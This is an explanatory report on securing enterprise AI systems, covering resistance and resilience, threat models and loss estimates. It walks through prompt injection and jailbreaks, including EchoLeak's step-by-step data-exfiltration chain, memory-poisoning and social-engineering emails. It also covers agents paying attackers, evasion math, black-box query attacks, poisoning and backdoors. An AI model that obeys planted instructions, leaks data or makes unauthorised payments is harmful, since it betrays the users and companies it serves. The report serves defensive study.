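# Defending Enterprise AI Models Against Adversarial Attacks: Resistance, Resilience and How Each Is Tested

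## What resistance and resilience mean for a deployed model

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make a model, or the software around it, act against the interests of its owner or users. A fraudster who splits one large transfer into twenty small ones to get past a bank's fraud detector is attacking a model. So is someone who hides a line of text in an invoice, hoping the software that processes it will follow the line as an instruction. Companies face these attacks because they use models for tasks where a wrong output costs money, such as reading email, approving payments, writing code and screening users' posts.

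Researchers call the field adversarial machine learning, and it is much older than today's chatbots. In a poisoning attack, someone plants bad data for a model to learn from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first such attacks to 2006, against a system that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025. It warns that nobody has proved the machine-learning algorithms in wide use secure, as cryptographers can for some of their methods under stated conditions, and that developers adopt many defences simply because they appear to work.

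A company has to work on resistance and resilience separately. Resistance is the ability to keep an attack from succeeding. Resilience is the ability to limit the harm when an attack succeeds anyway, restore normal service and remove the weakness. A system can have strong resistance but very poor resilience. For example, if an assistant is almost never tricked but has unlimited access to the company's bank account and keeps no record of its actions, one successful attack could be disastrous.

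### What a company actually deploys

A hypothetical manufacturer's accounts department uses an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and invoices, looks up the matching purchase orders and prepares payments. The assistant relies on a language model, which produces text by predicting what should follow the text it receives. An outside provider almost certainly trained the model, first on a vast amount of data, much of it from the internet, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The manufacturer either sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, or downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs the model itself.

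The company then writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that goes before every request. It also connects a store of documents. Software finds the passages relevant to each request and adds them to the model's input, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, the company connects tools, such as the payment system and the mail server.

The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that an attacker typed into a web form.

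With tools attached, the assistant becomes an agent. The current US government definition, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), describes an agent as a system that takes in information and carries out actions on its own in pursuit of a given goal. Such a system is typically one or more generative models plus software that equips them with tools. (Federal agencies have had to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general since an executive order of September 2026.) An agent works in a loop in which the model's output triggers an action, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model produces the next step. One bad document early in the loop can therefore affect every later step.

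Responsibility for these parts is split, roughly as follows.

| Part | Who normally sets it | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, safety training | Provider | Planting data on websites the provider collects from |
| Provider's own filters and usage limits | Provider | Sending queries |
| System prompt | Company | Supplying text that overrides it |
| Retrieved documents | Company picks the sources, outsiders write many of them | Sending an invoice, editing a web page |
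| Tools and their permissions | Company | Deceiving the model that operates them |
| User messages | Users | Opening or stealing an account |

The provider cannot see that one of the tools moves money, and the company cannot retrain the provider's model, so it inherits the same weaknesses as every other customer. If the company downloads the weights, it can retrain the model and must supply its own filters, but it still depends on training that somebody else did. This division of responsibility causes difficulty after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on incident notification.

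Predictive models, which output a label or a score, are simpler, and many companies have more of them. A fraud detector, for example, takes the amount, time, place and history of a transaction and returns a score, and the bank blocks every transaction that scores above a threshold. A predictive model has no system prompt to override and no tools to hijack. The company often trains it on its own records, and so controls the training data, the threshold and the response to an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial uses. Agents get more attention, but a fraudster has at least as much reason to study predictive models.

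### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim "our model is secure" is meaningless, because any system is secure against a weak enough attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues base their classification of attackers' goals on the three traditional concerns of computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely service, for instance by feeding a model inputs that take enormous computation to process. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a payment to the wrong account or a "not fraud" label. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, such as a customer's records. Vassilev and colleagues also include theft of the model itself in this category, which a conventional security team would probably call "confidentiality".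 Generative models add a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user tries to make the model produce something its owner has forbidden.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's design and, in the broad sense used in the taxonomy, which defences are in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out, but testers have good reason to assume a white-box attacker, because this shows how the system holds up in the worst case and doesn't rely on the defence staying secret.

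Attackers also differ in how much access they have. An attacker targeting a predictive model may control part of the training data and perhaps its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs to the finished model. Others may only be able to send queries and see the answers. Fraudsters usually have some control over the inputs and some ability to query the model, since they choose the details of their own transactions and learn whether the bank let them through.

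The list for generative models is shorter but has one important addition. The taxonomy calls it resource control, meaning the ability to change a document, web page or message that the model will take in while running. At the invented manufacturer, anybody who can email an invoice has this ability, even without a password or an account.

A threat model for the accounts assistant might describe an outsider who wants a payment sent to their own bank account, knows only that some kind of AI handles invoices, and can send as many emails as they like. A second might describe an employee who wants to see colleagues' salaries, has read the system prompt, and can question the assistant all day. A defence might well stop nearly all of the outsider's attempts but few of the employee's, so a success rate applies only to the threat model under which it was measured.

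NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the March 2025 taxonomy on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December, and the March 2025 edition remains the current final version.

### Three sets of definitions

"Resistance" and "resilience" have no settled meanings in AI security, and two bodies that companies are likely to consult distinguish between them differently.

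*AI Resilience* (Spleiss, 2024), a paper for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, starts from a definition of resilience in psychology: resisting stressors, recovering from them and growing from them. Its AI version has three matching parts, and it proposes a numerical score for each. Resistance is the ability to maintain a required minimum performance despite intrusion, manipulation, misuse or abuse. Resilience is the time, capacity and capability needed to return to that minimum after an incident. Plasticity is lasting change, which can be bad, like a broken bone, or good, like the benefit of training.

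"Resilience" confusingly names both the whole and one of its parts. A bigger problem is that the definitions depend on the required minimum, which each company has to choose for itself. This is fairly easy for a fraud detector, which might have to catch a certain share of fraud without too many false alarms. The accounts assistant might have two separate minimums, that no money ever goes to an unapproved account and that suppliers get paid on time. An attack can breach one without affecting the other.

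*AI Resilience & Diversity* (Spleiss, 2024), a blog post by the same author a month after the paper, calls resistance "robustness" and sets a higher bar for it, requiring the system to withstand threats "without compromising performance or changing functionality". Suppose a detector normally catches 95% of fraud, the required minimum is 90%, and an attack lowers its catch rate to 91%. The detector has shown resistance under the paper's definition but not robustness under the blog post's.

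NIST uses "resilience" more broadly, to include what the Cloud Security Alliance paper calls resistance. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep functioning through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. The same passage also describes resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event, and treats it as one part of security. NIST defines robustness separately, as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, whether or not anyone is attacking. NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity programmes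 and climate change, which gives no particular reason to expect new definitions of resilience.

From here on, resistance means keeping attacks from succeeding, as in the Cloud Security Alliance paper. Resilience covers everything that helps once an attack has succeeded: limiting the harm, restoring service and repairing the weakness. Limiting the harm is close to NIST's safe degradation, and repairing the weakness is the useful half of plasticity. The label on a published figure may not match these definitions, so readers should check what it measures. For example, the "Resilience Gap" from the benchmark consortium MLCommons measures resistance.

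Separating resistance from resilience is useful because different people handle them. Resistance depends heavily on the provider, who trains the model, while resilience depends mostly on the company deploying it, which decides what the model can access, what the logs record and who is on call at night.

### When the model is deceived and the system holds

Suppose the manufacturer's payment system rejects payments to any bank account that staff have not approved. If an attacker's invoice tricks the assistant into preparing a payment to a new account, the payment system rejects it and the attacker gains nothing.

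A test of the model alone would count that attack as a success, because the model followed the instructions in the invoice, but a test of the whole system would count it as a failure, because no money moved. Containment, meaning limits outside the model on what a deceived model can reach, change or send, can therefore be classed as either resilience or resistance. It is resilience if only the model is considered, since it reduces the harm of a successful attack, and resistance if the whole system is considered, since it keeps the attacker from getting the company's money.

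Both views are valid, but a rate measured one way can't be meaningfully compared with a rate measured the other way. A vendor could quote a system-level rate for its own product and a model-level rate for a competitor's, and the comparison would be misleading even though both numbers were accurate. It is more honest to report both how often attackers deceive the model and how often they gain anything by doing so. The difference between the two rates is a reasonable measure of how much containment contributes.

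Official advice has been moving towards containment. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that an output controlled by an attacker can do less damage. In October 2026 NIST published design principles for agents that keep an agent's permissions separate from whatever it attempts. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are the vendors' term for filters, the separate checks that screen what enters or leaves a model.

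An agent is harder to contain than an ordinary infected computer, though. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May workshop worried that cutting off a single machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and connected services.

### Putting both into one sum

Resistance and resilience compete for the same budget, so it helps to express them in the same unit. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes draft guidance that encourages this for technology risk in general: state it in financial and other terms that executives can set beside their other risks. A simple version for attacks on a model is:

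expected loss = attempts × success rate × (immediate damage + hourly cost × hours to recover)

In this invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts on the accounts assistant in a year, and 0.2% succeed, causing 20 incidents. Each incident does $5,000 of immediate damage and takes 15 hours to recover from. Recovery costs $1,000 an hour in staff time and delayed payments, or $15,000 per incident. The total is $20,000 per incident and $400,000 for the year.

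If the company improves resistance and halves the attack success rate to 0.1%, it has 10 incidents at $20,000 each, and the loss falls to $200,000. If it instead keeps the same model and cuts recovery from 15 hours to 5, it still has 20 incidents, but each costs $10,000, so the loss is also $200,000. Doing both reduces the loss to $100,000. If faster recovery takes a weekend of work on logs and backups, while a lower attack success rate means waiting for the provider's next model, faster recovery is clearly the better choice.

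The result depends on how much of the cost is immediate damage and how much builds up during recovery. If each success instead did $19,000 of immediate damage and took one hour to recover from, the total would still be $400,000, but even instant recovery would save only $20,000. Fast recovery does little when money is permanently lost or data has leaked, so the company has to prevent the attack or contain it.

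Even a low success rate can make incidents almost certain over many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of the 10,000 succeeds is about 2 in a billion at a success rate of 0.2% and about 1 in 22,000 at 0.1%. The company should plan for incidents either way. The attacker also chooses the number of attempts, and doubling it to 20,000 cancels out either of the $200,000 improvements.

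The formula's weakest point is that it assumes attempts are independent, and real ones are not. An attacker who finds a trick that works will reuse it until somebody fixes the weakness, so slow repair raises the success rate as well as the harm from each incident. The formula also doesn't account for overlapping incidents. Twenty 15-hour recoveries take 300 hours of work, which is manageable over a year but impossible in a 168-hour week. Spleiss makes a similar general point that a system can recover only while the combined severity and frequency of disruptions stay below some critical threshold.

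The boundary problem also affects the loss calculation. With the original figures, if approved-account checks block half of the 20 fraudulent payments and a blocked payment needs no follow-up, only 10 incidents remain and the loss is $200,000. But a blocked payment still means that somebody got the assistant to misbehave, and a careful company would stop the assistant and investigate. If that takes the same 15 hours, the checks save only the immediate damage in 10 cases, which is $50,000, and the loss is $350,000. Containment therefore saves much more for a company that can tell quickly that nothing else went wrong.

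An expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how losses are distributed. Twenty losses of $20,000 and a single loss of $400,000 add up to the same amount, though a small firm might survive the smaller losses and not the large one. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by both the degree of threat and the severity of the outcome. They decline to say how much risk is acceptable because, in their view, that depends on the application.

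## Attacks carried in the text a model reads

The manufacturer's assistant receives its system prompt, the employee's request and the invoice as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the sequence.

Developers usually insert markers to show where the company's instructions end and the invoice begins, and providers train models to prioritize the company's instructions. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is only a tendency learned in training. If a line in the invoice looks enough like an instruction, the most likely continuation may be text that carries it out, and if the model has tools, that text can set up a payment. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't depend on a programming error, because the model processes the invoice the same way it processes everything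 else.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Vassilev and colleagues compared this weakness to SQL injection. The two share a cause, since in both a system treats data as a command. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same fix to work for both.

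SQL injection is possible when a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, because the right punctuation in that text can end the command and start another. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, so the defence works against every input, including new attacks.

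A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can try to add one by training the model to favour certain instructions, labelling outside text as data, or screening for attacks. David C thinks some of this is worth doing, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

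David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a long-standing term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that anyone whose text the model reads may end up using its tools. David C advises that the job may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting those tools.

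A complete fix may still be possible, and David C says only that there is a good chance one will never arrive. But the history of SQL injection is not encouraging. Even though that problem has a complete fix, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made them rare.

### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

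A jailbreak tries to get a model to break its provider's rules. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse a harmful request, but no separate code enforces the refusal, so a user can search for wording that makes compliance more likely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions the "DAN" jailbreak, in which users had ChatGPT play a role to get around its restrictions. Role-play can work because training also rewards the model for following instructions and staying in character, which conflicts with the training to refuse. Other jailbreaks put the request in a form that safety training barely covered, such as a rare language or a code.

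In direct injection, the user tries to make the model disregard the company's instructions, perhaps to have it do a different task or reveal its system prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who used a two-sentence request to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its hidden instructions.

In indirect injection, an attacker who isn't using the system writes a web page, an email or a file and waits for the assistant to read it on a user's behalf.

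| Attack | Who attacks | Who is harmed | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user | The provider, and anyone the user turns the output against | Reputation, and possibly its access to the provider's model |
| Direct injection | A user | The company, and sometimes its other customers | Its system prompt, unearned refunds, any records the assistant can open |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | The user and the company | Anything the assistant can read or do for that user |

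Jailbreaks and indirect injections use overlapping techniques, and an injected web page may well contain jailbreak wording. The distinction still matters when a company responds to an attack. It can close the account of a customer who keeps trying jailbreaks, but the account involved in an indirect injection belongs to the victim.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal sites and chat history. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click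 AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' own account. In general terms, the attack ran like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message has no malicious attachment, never mentions AI and reads like business instructions for a person. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot's software retrieves passages related to the question, so an email about a single topic would seldom come up. The researchers wrote a long one with sections on many common personnel topics and put the instructions in each.
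3. Copilot's model now has the attacker's text and the company's confidential material in the same input. Following the instructions, it picks out the most sensitive item and adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. The address appears in Copilot's answer. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
5. The address is supposedly that of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click. The request itself carries the secret.
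6. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch other addresses on request, and it forwards the secret to the attacker.

The instructions also had Copilot leave the email out of its list of sources. "Zero-click" here means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, only use Copilot as usual.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral record partial repairs in April and a full fix on Microsoft's servers in May. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected them before the fix. The Next Web gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

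Only some of the failures involved AI. The filter misclassified the email and the model followed its instructions, but the link remover and the image rule failed in the way web software has failed for decades. If the link remover had recognised the address, the attacker would have received nothing, even though the model had followed the email's instructions.

Microsoft has since fixed several similar flaws. The Next Web describes two that needed one click from the victim: Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot, and SearchLeak, in the business version. In December 2026 the same research group, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click flaws under the name ReLeak. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, one of them again sent data out through Teams. Another had Copilot save a document containing the attacker's address, which a Microsoft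 service then visited while inspecting the file. The third used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft fixed all three between mid-September and mid-November. Blocking the routes data can leave by one at a time is slow when an assistant connects to so many services.

### From commands to social engineering

The ReLeak researchers noticed that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed a version that looked like a routine business requirement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes attacks shifting in the same direction. Early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include a command for AI agents. As models got better at ignoring such commands, the most effective attacks came to resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people.

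OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of errands that includes finding an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox. Further down, the email claims that the assistant has full authorisation to submit these details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

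That figure comes from one email and one request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. Such a broad request encourages an assistant to follow up on whatever it finds. Asking for a two-line summary would probably have been safer. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, and a result from 2025 is weak evidence about current models.

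A real colleague could have sent most of that email. It is malicious because its claims are false, and a filter that sees only the text can't check whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends treating an agent like a human customer-service worker, whose employer caps the refunds they can give because some customers will certainly fool them. OpenAI also says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no rate.

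### Injected text that persists

An injection normally disappears when a conversation ends, because the software discards the model's input. But many assistants have a memory, a set of saved notes that software adds to the input of each new conversation. If injected text gets the assistant to save the attacker's instruction as a note, that instruction comes back in every new conversation, looking like one of the user's own preferences, even if the assistant never reads the original page or email again.

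Researchers at the security company Varonis demonstrated this against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack they called CoSnitch. According to the United Nations University (UNU), a user only had to ask Copilot to summarise a crafted web page. The planted notes survived password changes, sign-outs and switching devices, and the reliable way to remove them was to go through Copilot's memory settings by hand. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of a conference talk, describes a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory, combined with a way of sending data out. Microsoft has patched that too.

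A document store can have the same effect without any memory feature. An email like EchoLeak's would stay in the mailbox until somebody deleted it, and the assistant could retrieve it the next time a question matched. If the whole company shares the store, one planted document could reach every employee who asks about its topic. Restarting the assistant wouldn't remove the document.

### What attackers have put on the web

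To see what people attempt in practice, beyond what researchers have shown to be possible, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers looked for well-known injection phrases. Most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had the Gemini model judge whether each match was a real attempt, then checked the results by hand.

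Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Other site owners tried to get certain context into AI summaries, have their business recommended, or keep AI visitors away. A few attempts aimed to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but they were crude, and Google thought most came from individuals running experiments or pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the starting number could have been very small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, the same wording appeared on several sites, which suggested to Forcepoint that some attackers share tools.

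For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). After checking the matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387.

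The paper calls the practice widespread, which seems overstated, because the Common Crawl figures amount to about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and many of these operators were trying to protect their content.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
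|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some injections have several aims.

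About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code and the headers a server sends with the page. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether hiding injections this way affects how often models follow them. They had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when the page was reduced to plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% of the time when they received its full code.

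The likely reason is that plain text doesn't show that the author had hidden a sentence from human readers. A company that strips web pages down to save money on processing may therefore make injections more effective. The comparison is not fully reliable, because the full code was too long for some models and about a fifth of those runs ended in errors. In six cases a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

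Khodayari and colleagues also conclude that injections last a long time, because 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. But a snapshot taken on one date over-represents the injections that stay up longest. When the team rechecked injections in the visible parts of pages three months later, about a third had disappeared.

The more serious limitation is that both this scan and Google's relied on known phrases. Nearly all the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were blunt attempts to replace the model's task. An email like the one OpenAI described contains none of those phrases, so the scans provide little evidence of how common more persuasive injections are.

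### Injections aimed at AI reviewers

Some attackers add text to their code to mislead the models that screen it. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 its researchers found a script padded with thousands of lines, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which the researchers scattered up to 1,000 such notices through each of 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 calls.

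Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Four of the other six models caught more scripts with the notices than without them, and the average across all seven fell only from 68% to 67%. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven did better than with none, apparently because so much reassurance is itself suspicious.

Cloudflare also reports a "bypass zone", in which detection fell to 53% when notices made up less than 1% of a file. File size probably explains this more than the notices do. A few notices make up so little of a file only if the file is large, and the models did badly on large files even without notices. They caught 94% of notice-free scripts under 100 kilobytes but only 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Adding 20 notices to the largest scripts lowered detection to 12%. Cloudflare concludes that hiding bad code in a large, harmless library works better than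 trying to persuade the reviewer.

### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Researchers developed EchoLeak, ReLeak and CoSnitch. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in the sense that it targeted a real product. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and the ReLeak researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws they found.

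Criminals have tried to attack models this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for programmers contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, four made the payment. The other campaign used a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website, with hidden text presenting the copy as the authoritative site. Two models rated the copy as legitimate, but none did when they also had the real site to compare it with. In 2025 an attacker also got destructive instructions into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q.

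As of early December 2026, none of these investigations had named a company that lost money or data to an injected instruction. This is somewhat reassuring, since criminals with a reliable method would presumably use it at scale, and Google saw no sign of that in early 2026.

It isn't strong evidence of safety, however. The scans covered public web pages, while the Copilot attacks mostly arrived by email, which outside researchers can't search. A company has little reason to announce that its assistant leaked data, and it may never learn of the leak. According to Reddy and Gujral, an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image.

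## Attacks on classifiers, training data and the model itself

A fraud detector takes in only numbers, so it can't follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. But fraudsters choose many of those numbers, and some of their past transactions end up in the records the bank uses to train its next detector.

### How evasion works

Evasion means changing an input so that a predictive model misjudges it. Researchers usually write the attacker's problem like this:

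maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. δ is the list of changes the attacker makes, and ε is the most they may change any one input. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small on given data, whereas evasion leaves the model fixed and adjusts the data to make the loss large.

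Suppose a very simple detector computes

score = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃

and the bank blocks every transaction that scores above 0.5. A fraudulent transaction with all three inputs equal to 1 scores 0.60, so the bank blocks it. Now let the attacker change each input by up to 0.1. Lowering the first and third inputs and raising the second gives

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.44

and the payment goes through. No single change would have been enough, since even the most useful one only lowers the score to 0.52.

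The total drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. That sum tends to grow with the number of inputs, which helps explain why models with many inputs can be fragile. If a detector had 100 inputs with a weight of 0.1 each, the same 0.1 change to every input would move its score by 1.

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each input would affect the loss. Vassilev and colleagues describe two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method moves every input once in the harmful direction, much as in the example. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any input that has gone past the limit.

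### Attacking a model from outside

Calculating a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a fraudster rarely has. But if the detector returns its score, the fraudster can estimate the gradient by querying it. In the example, raising the first input by 0.1 moves the score from 0.60 to 0.68, so its weight is 0.8, and two more queries reveal the other weights. Real models take more work, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some methods work even if the attacker learns only whether the model accepted an input. They start from an accepted input and gradually change it towards the one the attacker wants, making sure the model still accepts it.

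A thousand queries is still a lot for a card thief, because every query is a real payment attempt and the bank may cancel the card after a few refusals. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses its gradients to craft an input that fools it, and sends that input to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same job tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers used such a substitute to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

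Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a substitute. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika, alongside older tools, to identify each file's type and send it to the right specialised scanner. Google released Magika as open-source software. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running a version with the same parameters, which gave the researchers white-box access to part of a production system. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. Gmail might then send a malicious PDF, for example, to a scanner meant for Windows programs.

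The 90% rate applies to the model alone, and the team treated getting past Gmail's whole pipeline as a proof of concept. They worked with Google's permission and sent the malware only to themselves. Google has since deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### What fraudsters and malware authors can change

An attacker can slightly change any pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph, but has less freedom with a transaction. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacking card-fraud detectors, assumes that attackers can't change fixed facts about a card and don't know the features that the bank calculates from many transactions. In the worked example, the attacker could still reach 0.49 and get through if the second input were fixed, but could get no lower than 0.52 if the first were fixed.

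The inputs also have to be consistent with each other. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per input after rescaling. When they ignored the consistency rules during the attack and discarded impossible records afterwards, such as loans whose instalments didn't match their terms, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained, so a tester using this method would have thought the model almost immune. When they enforced the rules during the attack and changed only what a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3.

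However, realistic limits don't always help the attacker. On a dataset of online payments, Zeng and colleagues found more valid attacks when they enforced the format rules during the search. But they found far less room for attack once they also ruled out changes to fields a fraudster can't control.

Results on anonymised data are especially hard to interpret. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes a successful attack on a card-fraud model whose inputs are mostly statistical blends of transaction details. The attack shifted each blend, and the time, by about 2.2. The paper calls the time "nearly unchanged" and cites this as a sign that such attacks target the abstract inputs, but the time looks unchanged only because it started at 48,884. More importantly, nobody can set a statistical blend directly, so a thief would have to find a real purchase that produced the right values.

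Attackers who alter malware to evade detection face their own constraints. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), the altered program must still do its job, survive any processing the defender applies and look plausible, and the attacker must have a practical way to make the change. For detectors that monitor network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses the sensible rule that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine replies.

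The limit ε is a poor fit here for another reason. In image research, it keeps changes too small for a person to notice. But fraud investigators only look at the transactions with the highest scores, so probably nobody will ever look at a successful attack, and the attacker can change the inputs under their control as much as they like. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about malware, where a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does damage.

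### Poisoning and backdoors

Training reduces a model's error across all its examples, so every example has some influence on the result. Poisoning exploits this by planting examples in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on a spam filter in which the attacker planted spam emails full of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these emails would associate those words with spam and start blocking legitimate messages. The filter's owner would probably notice, because its measured accuracy would fall sharply.

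The attacker doesn't always have to control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to the shared platforms that security companies use to collect malware, and antivirus software will label it. A bank that trains a model on its own records is also exposed. A fraudster could make months of harmless payments in an unusual pattern, let the bank record them as legitimate, and then use the same pattern to steal.

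A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour they want. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

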